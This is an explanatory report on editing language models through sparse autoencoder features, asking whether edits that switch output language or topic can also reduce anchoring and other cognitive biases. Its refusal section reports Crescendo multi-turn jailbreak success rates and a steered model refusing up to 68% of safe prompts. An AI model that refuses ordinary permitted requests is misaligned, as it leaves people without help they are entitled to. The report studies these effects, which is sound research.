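# Do sparse autoencoder feature edits that work on simple behaviours also work on cognitive biases?

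## What are sparse features, and how is a model edited with them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few active features, drawn from many thousands. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one is active on Portuguese text and another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Since each feature is a direction in the model's activity, researchers can switch it off or turn it up while the model runs and see how the output changes. Such edits can change simple behaviours, such as which language the model writes in. It is much less clear whether they can change cognitive biases, such as a model's tendency to raise an estimate because the question mentions an irrelevant large number.

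### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and whose units are the model's neurons. Both parts read the running vector at a position, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. A change to the residual stream at layer 12 can therefore affect everything the later layers compute for that token, but it doesn't affect the earlier layers' computations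 for it.

Most neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron tends to be active in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition. A vector of a thousand numbers has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If a model stores concepts as directions, it can therefore hold far more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few are present at once. Each concept is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Small artificial networks show this effect, but for large models it remains a hypothesis.

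Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether the SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use the explanations to predict new activations. By this measure, the features were significantly more interpretable. The gap may be narrower elsewhere. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a contrary claim in its title, where "key-value memories" are the MLP's own units.

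### The SAE equations

Write $x$ for the residual-stream vector at one token position after one layer. The SAE encodes it into feature activations $z$ and then decodes these into an approximate copy $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are numbers that training adjusts. The activation $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, written $d_i$ from here on, is the feature's decoder direction. The copy is then $b_{dec} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$, with nearly all of the terms equal to zero. (Some authors say "latent" for what is here a feature, to avoid implying that every unit of an SAE matches a real concept in the model.)

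Training runs the SAE over activations from a huge sample of text and looks for a small value of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

which is the version Templeton and colleagues used. The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises activation, so the SAE has to make do with few features at a time. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The length of $d_i$ appears in the second term to close a loophole: without it, training could shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to match, which lowers the penalty and changes nothing else.

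Later experiments often use two SAE variants. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE keeps an activation only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature.

Researchers do not specify which features an SAE should find. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards, by reading the passages that activate it most and describing what they have in common. The label describes when the feature is active, but a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no effect on the output. Researchers edit features partly to test whether the model uses them. The set of features also depends on the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with about 1 million features, two in one with 4 million and eleven in one with 34 million. Switching off one of the eleven presumably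 removes much less of the model's representation of San Francisco than switching off the single one.

The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to copy, and it can be large. In the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the copy explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be in $e$. Only about 60% of London's boroughs had an identifiable feature in the largest SAE, although the model could list them all. The SAE may represent some of the other boroughs through combinations of features, so a missing feature does not prove that the information is missing.

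A more practical way to measure the loss is to replace $x$ with the copy in the model and record how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used this as their main measure of the copy's faithfulness, but noted that the field has no agreed metric for SAE quality.

### Ablation, clamping and steering

Every feature edit changes one or more activations or adds a decoder direction, and the remaining layers then run on the altered vector $x'$.

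Clamping holds the activation of feature $i$ at a chosen value $c$. Templeton and colleagues split $x$ into the SAE's copy and the reconstruction error, replace $z_i$ with $c$ in the copy, and add the error back unchanged:

$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - z_i)\,d_i + e = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

Ablating a feature means clamping its activation $z_i$ to zero, which gives $x' = x - z_i d_i$, or to its average $\bar{z}_i$, which gives $x' = x + (\bar{z}_i - z_i)\,d_i$.

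Steering adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction, whatever the feature's activation was:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

Steering always keeps the reconstruction error, because it doesn't replace $x$ with the SAE's copy. Ablation and clamping keep the error only if the experimenter adds it back. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) give both versions of the formula in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, and they kept the error in their experiments on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. If an experimenter drops the error, the edit changes feature $i$ as intended but also removes everything the SAE could not copy.

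A small example shows how much this can matter. The activation vector has three numbers, $x = (5, 4, 1)$, and the SAE has two features and no offsets. (A real SAE has many more features than the vector has numbers.) The decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the rows of the encoder matrix are $(1, -0.75, 0)$ and $(0, 1.25, 0)$.

Encoding gives $z_1 = 5 - 3 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1.25 \times 4 = 5$. Decoding gives $\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5, 4, 0)$. The SAE has no feature for the third number, so the reconstruction error is $e = (0, 0, 1)$. Ablating the first feature sets $z_1 = 0$, so the decoder returns $(3, 4, 0)$, and adding the error back gives $x' = (3, 4, 1)$.

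A second token has $x = (1, 4, 1)$. The encoder computes $1 - 3 = -2$ for the first feature, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is inactive. The copy is $(3, 4, 0)$ and the error is $(-2, 0, 1)$. The table shows what each edit to the first feature does to the two vectors.

| Edit to the first feature | Formula | (5, 4, 1) becomes | (1, 4, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero, error added back | $x - z_1 d_1$ | (3, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
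| Ablation to zero, error dropped | $\hat{x} - z_1 d_1$ | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| Clamping at 6, error added back | $x + (6 - z_1)\,d_1$ | (9, 4, 1) | (7, 4, 1) |
| Steering with $\alpha = 6$ | $x + 6\,d_1$ | (11, 4, 1) | (7, 4, 1) |
| Directional ablation | $x - (d_1 \cdot x)\,d_1$ | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |

The feature was not active on the second token, so ablating it should change nothing, and it doesn't when the error is added back. When the error is dropped, the vector still moves from (1, 4, 1) to (3, 4, 0), entirely because of the SAE's inaccuracy. In practice, the damage from this inaccuracy varies. O'Brien and colleagues found that running Phi-3 Mini on the SAE's copy alone, with no feature edited, left its benchmark scores largely unaffected.

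The operation in the last row, which some papers also call ablating a feature, removes everything in $x$ that lies along the feature's direction, including what other features contributed. In the example, it removes all 5 units from the first vector, although the feature contributed only 2. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) presents a method for finding features specific to one language and uses this operation to test them. For steering, it combines several features into one vector by summing their decoder directions, each weighted by the feature's average activation on the target language.

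Researchers choose the strength of an edit by trial and error. Templeton and colleagues clamped each feature at every token position and measured the clamp in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training text. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times that maximum, and interesting results typically required values outside the feature's natural range. They guess that this is because a feature normally activates together with several related ones, so a single feature has to be exaggerated to have the effect of the group. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. An edit that needs ten times the natural maximum shows that the direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. Ablation tests that reliance more directly, because it removes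 only activation that is already present.

Dense steering edits a model without an SAE. The experimenter runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the residual-stream vectors for each set, and uses the difference between the averages as the direction to add or subtract. This requires choosing a behaviour in advance, whereas SAE features are learned without choosing one. The two methods are easy to confuse because both end by adding a vector.

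### Where the SAEs come from

Olshausen and Field introduced sparse dictionary learning, the idea underlying SAEs, in the 1990s to model neurons in the brain. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, using a one-layer model, and Cunningham and colleagues showed that SAEs could extract interpretable features from small language models. In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders could not build on that work directly because they had no access to the model's internals.

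Open collections of SAEs changed this, and most later experiments use one of two. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Its main release has more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, with over 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that training it took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, which explains why few research groups train such a set themselves. The other collection is *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which has 256 SAEs of a modified TopK type, trained on every layer and sublayer of Llama-3.1-8B, in sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. A successor to Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, appeared in 2025 for the Gemma 3 models. Wong and colleagues use it together with Llama Scope. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses its transcoders, which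 are related networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, rather than its SAEs.

Both 2024 collections mainly cover base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The only instruction-tuned model in Gemma Scope is the 9B version, and only three of its layers are covered. An experimenter who wants to edit other layers or other chat models has to train new SAEs, or use the base model's SAEs and hope that they still fit.

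### Simple behaviours and cognitive biases

A reader can recognise a simple behaviour from a single output, such as a reply in French, a mention of a bridge or a refusal. A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in a model's answers caused by something that should not matter, so detecting one requires comparing answers. For example, a model's proposal to spend 70% of a budget on advertising may be reasonable, and does not show bias on its own.

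The standard remedy is a pair of prompts that differ only in the biasing cue. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) introduces 30,000 such tests. In one test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, the model plays a marketing manager allocating a budget to promote a new service package. The control prompt asks which allocation level the manager chooses from eleven options between 0% and 100%. The other prompt is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The 87 comes from a number generator and carries no information about the budget.

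Suppose the model answers 40% to the control prompt and 70% to the prompt with the number. The bias shift is the difference of 30 percentage points. To put different biases on one scale from −1 to 1, Malberg and colleagues most often divide the difference by the larger of the two answers, which gives 0.43 here. Anchoring averaged 0.39 across the 20 models they tested, compared with 0.00 for a program that chose options at random. They reversed the order of the options in half of the tests because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. To judge an edit, the experimenter runs the same pair of prompts on the edited model. If the answers are now 40% and 45%, the shift has fallen from 30 points to 5 and the control answer is unchanged.

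Other designs pair the prompts differently. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), the control prompt contains one hint and the treatment prompts add a second. Each model answers every question 30 times to average out chance variation. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeats a classic question by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, about African countries in the United Nations, with a low anchor of 10 and a high anchor of 65. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, so it can detect a shift too small to change the model's answer. Comparing two anchors without a neutral prompt can show that the number matters, but not whether the low anchor lowers the answers or the high one raises them.

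Authors define "cognitive bias" differently. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer on tasks where that answer can be computed. This is stricter than a shift against a control prompt, because it excludes questions with no correct answer, such as a budget question. Authors also disagree about whether to include stereotyping, where a model fills a gap in a story with a social stereotype, and sycophancy, where it sides with the user's stated opinion against the evidence. Malberg and colleagues include stereotyping in their list of 30 cognitive biases but leave out sycophancy. Huang and colleagues also count stereotyped answers, and they add a separate family for biases that come from training on human feedback, where sycophancy would belong.

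Stereotyping and sycophancy both fit the wider definition, since a person's demographic group or a user's opinion should not change the answer. Both count as cognitive biases here, but they are kept separate from the biases of judgement and reasoning: anchoring, framing (giving a different answer when the same choice is worded differently) and belief bias (accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable). An SAE could plausibly have a feature for a stereotype, which has a topic, or for sycophancy, which has a visible trigger in the user's message. It is less clear what would activate a feature for anchoring.

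## On which simple behaviours do feature edits work?

Feature edits can change the topic and language of a model's output, and they can make the model refuse more often. They also tend to make the text worse or lower the model's scores on unrelated tests. An instruction in the prompt often produces the same change with fewer of these side effects.

### Topics and code errors

The best-known demonstrations are from Templeton and colleagues, who clamped single features of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Neither feature was active on these prompts before the edit. The effects matched the features' labels, even though the labels were based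 on quite different texts.

The researchers also clamped more abstract features. One is active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers clamped it high on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Another feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. Clamping this feature on code without any addition made the model respond as if the code added numbers.

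These results show only that feature edits can work on individual prompts, and Templeton and colleagues picked several of the features because their meaning was easy to state. Still, the code-error feature is encouraging for editing biases, because no particular word or topic marks code as wrong.

### Output language

Output language is easier to measure because a classifier can check every output. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched two Gemma models for the features whose activations differed most between English and Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French. Changing a single feature at one layer switched the output language with up to 90% success.

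*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes the opposite edit. Ablating one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's writing in French. The model could still understand French, and its general reasoning was intact as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The paper concludes that SAE edits in general are shallow, meaning that they change what a model produces but not what it knows. That is a broad conclusion to draw from features for single languages. A plausible explanation for the French result is that the feature mainly makes French words more likely as output, while comprehension relies on other features that the edit doesn't change.

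Removing knowledge seems to take a stronger edit than ablation, which sets features to zero. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that ablation was ineffective and that they had to scale the activations to negative values. Success with negative scaling is weaker evidence that the model was relying on the feature than success with ablation would be. The same is true of clamping a feature far above its natural maximum.

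A shallow edit is enough if the goal is only to stop a model writing French. An experimenter who wants to remove a tendency should also test for it in a different format, because it may survive wherever the edited feature doesn't affect the output.

All of these edits depend on finding the right feature. Choosing the features that are most active on French text works badly, because many of them respond to punctuation or whitespace and are active in every language. LangFIR, the method of Wong and colleagues, filters these out using random token sequences. For each of 100 sentences in the target language, it generates a sequence of similar length by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. At the default threshold, it keeps features that are active in all 100 sentences, except those that are also active in all 100 random sequences. In Llama 3.1 8B, this typically leaves fewer than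 five features per language.

The strongest remaining feature for each language is close to inactive on the other languages tested. When Wong and colleagues applied directional ablation to a language's top two features at a layer, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language and hardly changed on the others. English is an exception. It has few specific features, and ablating them had almost no effect at most layers. They suggest that information about English is mixed with general concepts and therefore spread over many features.

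They then used the features for steering. They prompted the models to translate from English without naming the target language, so the steering had to supply it. The score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. Averaged over three models, three datasets and twelve languages, LangFIR scored 21.8, compared with 20.5 for dense steering and 1.6 for no steering. Naming the language in the prompt scored 30.8. Without the filter, steering reached the target language about one-eighteenth as often. LangFIR's advantage over dense steering is small, but it needs only text in the target language, whereas dense steering requires matched sentences in several languages. LangFIR gave similar results with as few as 10 sentences.

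Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, measured how much steering reduces text quality. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B towards five languages with one feature at a time. On translation, 92% of the steered outputs were in the right language, compared with about 97% for prompting. But BLEU averaged only about 12 with steering and 32 with prompting. The steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly and then continued with meaningless text. These numbers are probably slightly too favourable to steering, because they are for the best-performing feature among several candidates.

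Steering worked better on a task where the model reads a passage and a question in English and has to answer in another language. The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were in the right language.

| Target language | Feature steering | Prompting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38% | 36% | 84% |
| Spanish | 80% | 29% | 95% |
| Chinese | 82% | 20% | 96% |

Among the answers in the right language, 55–71% were correct with steering and 62–75% with prompting, so steering reduced accuracy slightly. Wong and colleagues found the same reversal on a similar task, where LangFIR averaged 19.4 on a measure of answer quality and prompting averaged 10.8. They suspect the long English passage pulls the model towards English more strongly than the instruction can counteract. Zwirner and colleagues also used base models, and I expect the gap to be narrower in models trained to follow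 instructions.

Feature edits meant to change the output language can also fail completely. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, edited Gemma 3 4B only at the last token of a translation prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied in the residual-stream vector from a prompt that asked for English, or added a dense direction towards English, 76–97% of the outputs were in English. Ablating features of the original target language, adding features associated with English, or doing both left the share at 0–5%, as it was without any edit. Quadrupling the strength or switching between a small and a large SAE did not help.

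A bad SAE is an unlikely explanation, because the reconstruction error in this model was small. The problem seems to be that the English direction is not sparse at layers 15 and 16, where the dense edits start to work. At those layers, the 50 top-ranked features together captured only about half of the variance of the dense direction, compared with 80% at layer 13. The pattern was reversed for closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. At layers 24 and 25, the features captured 91–95% of the direction that separates these two, but even copying in the whole vector at the last token switched only 6–7% of outputs.

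These failures are compatible with the successes, which involved steering towards languages other than English, and Wong and colleagues found hardly any features specific to English. Qian and Scherrer also edited only a single token, and they caution that the relevant signal may be at other positions or require edits at several layers. Still, the result shows that a well-labelled feature and an accurate SAE do not guarantee a working edit, even for a behaviour as simple as output language.

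### Refusal

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe requests by clamping a feature to a high value. To find this feature, they recorded which features were active while the model refused one unsafe request, which gave fewer than 100 candidates. They then clamped candidates to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts to see which raised the refusal rate. One feature had the strongest and most consistent effect.

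The table shows the results for that feature at two strengths, and for a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety before it answers. Wild Guard and XSTest contain unsafe prompts and safe ones that look unsafe, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Crescendo is a set of attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, and GSM8K tests school-level maths.

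| Measure | No edit | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
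| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The edit makes the model more robust to unsafe requests, including multi-turn attacks. However, on Wild Guard the lower clamp raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 percentage points and refusals of safe prompts by 35, so the model mostly refused more of everything and did not get better at telling the two apart. The same problem can arise with a cognitive bias, since an edit that moves the answers to the biased and control prompts equally leaves the bias shift unchanged.

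The drop in benchmark scores is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, and accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including maths. The steered model chose option C far more often than any other option. The SAE's reconstruction error probably didn't cause the drop, because the researchers added it back.

To check whether refusal was a special case, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy. The model brought up philosophy in answers to unrelated questions, and some benchmark scores fell further than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave similar results to the earlier refusal experiment. Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts rose from 60% to 80%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.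 The drop in scores therefore seems to come from clamping features to high values and not from anything particular to refusal, although O'Brien and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism.

This may also be why ablating the French feature did so little damage. The feature is mostly inactive on an English exam question, so ablating it changes little, whereas clamping a feature at a high value changes the residual stream on every token. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as possibly unsafe, which would leave answers to ordinary questions unchanged. How to do this for a bias is less obvious, because the classifier would have to predict which prompts will trigger the bias.

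### Arbitrary concepts

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares steering methods on many different concepts. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and the steering has to work a given concept, such as baseball, into the response. Another language model rates the response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. With the ratings written as $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

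$$\frac{3}{1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + 1/r_3}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. An edit too weak to bring baseball into the poem therefore scores zero, as does one strong enough to turn the poem into gibberish.

SAE features did poorly on AxBench. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform them, and that prompting works much better than any of the edits. This negative result is important because AxBench tested a broad set of concepts instead of a few attractive examples.

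In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the features were better than their labels. The 2025 comparison took its labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features with descriptions written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs per forum.

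With these features and labels, clamping Gemma 2 9B did nearly as well on several of the forums as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. That is much better than the 2025 result but still worse than prompting. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared on the rating for including the concept alone, so the remaining gap must be largely in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and do not recommend it for production.

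I think their correction is mostly right, but better labels explain only part of the gain. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" names a simpler concept than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions do. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels, so some of the improvement comes from choosing better features. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength for each feature separately, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. However, 100 randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly in the new experiment as in the old one, which suggests the original scores were low largely because many features were mislabelled or unsuitable for steering.

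### What the successful cases share

Most of these behaviours involve distinctive words or topics. French and baseball have their own vocabularies, and refusals use stock phrases. A single feature could plausibly respond to such words or topics in the input and promote them in the output. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, an informal small-scale replication, weakly supports this. It compared texts that express the same content in different forms, such as a formula and a sentence, and found that the most specialised features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B mostly responded to the form. However, ablating such a feature changed Gemma's output in only 6 of 44 conditions. Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error and addition features are the main exceptions to the pattern of distinctive words or topics, and the evidence for them comes from a handful of prompts.

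The behaviours are also visible in a single output, so researchers can easily try many features and strengths and keep the ones that work. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, tested every feature at 20 strengths, with 20 responses at each strength.

Finally, the features are easy to find because researchers can collect text that has the relevant property. Wong and colleagues needed a few sentences in the target language, O'Brien and colleagues needed one refusal, and Stack Exchange users had already sorted their posts by topic. No comparable collection exists for anchoring, because one answer on its own does not reveal the bias.

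## Why might a cognitive bias resist such an edit?

Editing a suitable feature may still leave a cognitive bias in place, because many edits shift the answers to the biased and control prompts by about the same amount. An edit can make a model write French by pushing one output far enough, but to reduce anchoring it has to change the answer to the prompt with the irrelevant number while leaving the answer to the control prompt roughly unchanged.

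The derivation below is original to this report, not a published result. It uses anchoring as the test case because researchers have traced this bias inside language models in some detail, though without SAEs.

### The bias shift under a linear approximation

Suppose a model answers an estimation question by choosing from a list of options. One option is correct and another equals the anchor. The model gives each option a logit, which is a score that it then converts into a probability. Let

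$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor}), \qquad B = m_{\text{anchored}} - m_{\text{control}}$$

$m$ is positive when the model ranks the correct answer above the anchor. The bias shift $B$ is negative when the anchor shifts the answer towards it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) uses the same two quantities.

An edit adds a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at one layer. If $\delta$ is small, the later layers respond almost linearly, so $m$ changes by about $g \cdot \delta$. Here $g$ is the gradient of $m$, which gives the rise in $m$ per unit increase in each entry of the residual-stream vector. We assume for now that $g$ is the same for both prompts.

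Steering adds $\alpha\,d_i$ on both prompts, so it raises $m$ by $\alpha\,(g \cdot d_i)$ both times. The increases cancel in the subtraction, so $B$ does not change. Dense steering also adds a fixed vector, so it leaves $B$ unchanged too.

Ablation subtracts $z_i d_i$, and the activation $z_i$ can differ between the prompts. The new bias shift is

$$B' = B - (z_i^{\text{anchored}} - z_i^{\text{control}})\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

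Ablating a feature therefore changes $B$ only if the feature's activation differs between the two prompts and its direction affects the choice between the two answers. Ablating a feature that is equally active on both prompts leaves $B$ unchanged, however much the feature influences the answer.

Clamping at a value $c$ adds $(c - z_i)\,d_i$. Since $c$ is the same for both prompts, it cancels too, and the formula for $B'$ is the same as for ablation. To a first approximation, clamping a feature high therefore changes the bias by the same amount as ablating it, and the choice of $c$ only shifts both values of $m$ equally.

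Suppose $m$ is 1.0 on the control prompt and −0.5 on the anchored prompt, so $B$ is −1.5. The model ranks the correct answer above the anchor's value on the control prompt and below it on the anchored prompt. If three features are active only on the anchored prompt and each lowers $m$ by 0.3, they account for −0.9 of $B$, and the remaining −0.6 comes from elsewhere in the model.

| Edit | $m$, control | $m$, anchored | $B$ | Preferred answer with the anchor |
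|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Anchor |
| Steering that adds 1.0 to $m$ | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Correct |
| Ablating one feature | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 | Anchor |
| Ablating two features | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | Correct |
| Ablating all three | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Correct |

Steering corrects the answer, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would report a success, but the anchor has as much influence as before. It would still change the steered model's answer to any question on which the correct option leads by less than 1.5 without the anchor.

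Ablating only one feature removes a fifth of the bias, but the model's final answer is still the anchor. A researcher who tested features one at a time and looked only at the final answers would therefore discard all three. The same procedure works for output language because a single feature can be enough to switch it.

Measuring the anchor's effect in probabilities can also be misleading. If the model had only these two options, the anchor would lower the probability of the correct answer by 35 percentage points before steering and by 26 points afterwards, even though $B$ is the same. With strong enough steering, the probability would be close to 100% on both prompts, and the difference in probability would almost disappear.

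Steering is also harder when the model produces a number instead of choosing an option, because a direction that makes all estimates larger would offset the effect of a low anchor but add to the effect of a high one.

In a real model, the remaining −0.6 could be in the SAE's reconstruction error or in many features with tiny effects. If the edit covers only one token position, part of the −0.6 could also reach the answer through other positions, which later layers read directly. Large SAEs make the problem worse because they tend to split a concept into several features, as happened with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet.

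### Where the approximation fails

The gradient $g$ usually differs between prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. They used Gemma 2 2B and three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. If $g$ were constant, ablating a feature would always change the logits in the same direction, and only the size of the change would vary. Few features behaved like this. Features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly orderly effects, though these typically covered several directions. Features involved in tasks such as copying, where the right output depends on the prompt, mostly had diffuse effects.

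Anchoring resembles copying in this respect, because the number that biases the answer differs from prompt to prompt. A feature that helps carry this anchor to the answer would promote 15 in one prompt and 49 in another. Its effect on $m$ could still be consistent, because $m$ always refers to whichever option matches the anchor. However, a researcher could not recognise the feature from a fixed list of tokens it promotes.

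When the gradients differ, steering changes $B$ by $\alpha\,(g_{\text{anchored}} - g_{\text{control}}) \cdot d_i$, so it could reduce a bias. But we can't tell from the feature's label whether this quantity is positive or negative, and its sign could change from one question to the next.

The example also assumes that the effects of several features add up. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this on six simple behaviours in three models, including copying, subject-verb agreement and factual recall. For each prompt, they ablated random subsets of the 16 most active features and measured the response. They then fitted an additive model, which sums the effects of individual features, and checked its predictions on other subsets. They prove that an additive model is exact if the computation after the edit is linear plus a constant.

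For ablation, ranking the subsets by their summed effects gave an average correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking, and allowing for interactions between pairs of features raised this to almost 1. Factual recall was less additive than copying or agreement in all three models. Many anchoring questions ask for facts, so effects may be less additive for anchoring too.

The linear approximation worked much worse for steering. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering features in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on a difficult multiple-choice test. The features' individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding the effects of pairs still left 39%. The approximation is therefore more reliable for ablating a few active features than for steering with many at once. But these experiments compare subsets of features on the same prompt, so they cannot show whether an edit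 has the same effect on an anchored prompt as on its control.

Features can also substitute for one another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three features with nearly perpendicular directions. When the researchers suppressed one by steering in the negative direction, the model used the other two. Suppressing all three removed all three kinds of content, but at a high strength it left only sentence structure filled with placeholder tokens. If the three anchoring features in the example can substitute for one another, ablating one might leave $B$ close to −1.5 instead of −1.2.

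A bias might also depend on a combination of features that no single feature represents, and anchoring may well be an example. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which models with low confidence were susceptible to anchors even when they were accurate, whereas confidently wrong models could resist them. An irrelevant number would then matter mainly when the model is uncertain about the answer.

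In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for such combinations in a model with 3 billion parameters. He trained a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from a weighted sum of its features and from products of feature pairs. This removed 23% of the error, but about 95% of the correction came from the weighted sum.

Claflin then trained another SAE on this network and clamped one of its units. The clamp affected emotional words differently depending on whether they were formal or casual (p = 0.027). The evidence is weak, because he picked the unit from 7,500 for its sensitivity to these same categories. It shows at most that an ordinary list of features misses some information about combinations, and most of what the list missed was linear.

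### Anchoring pathways

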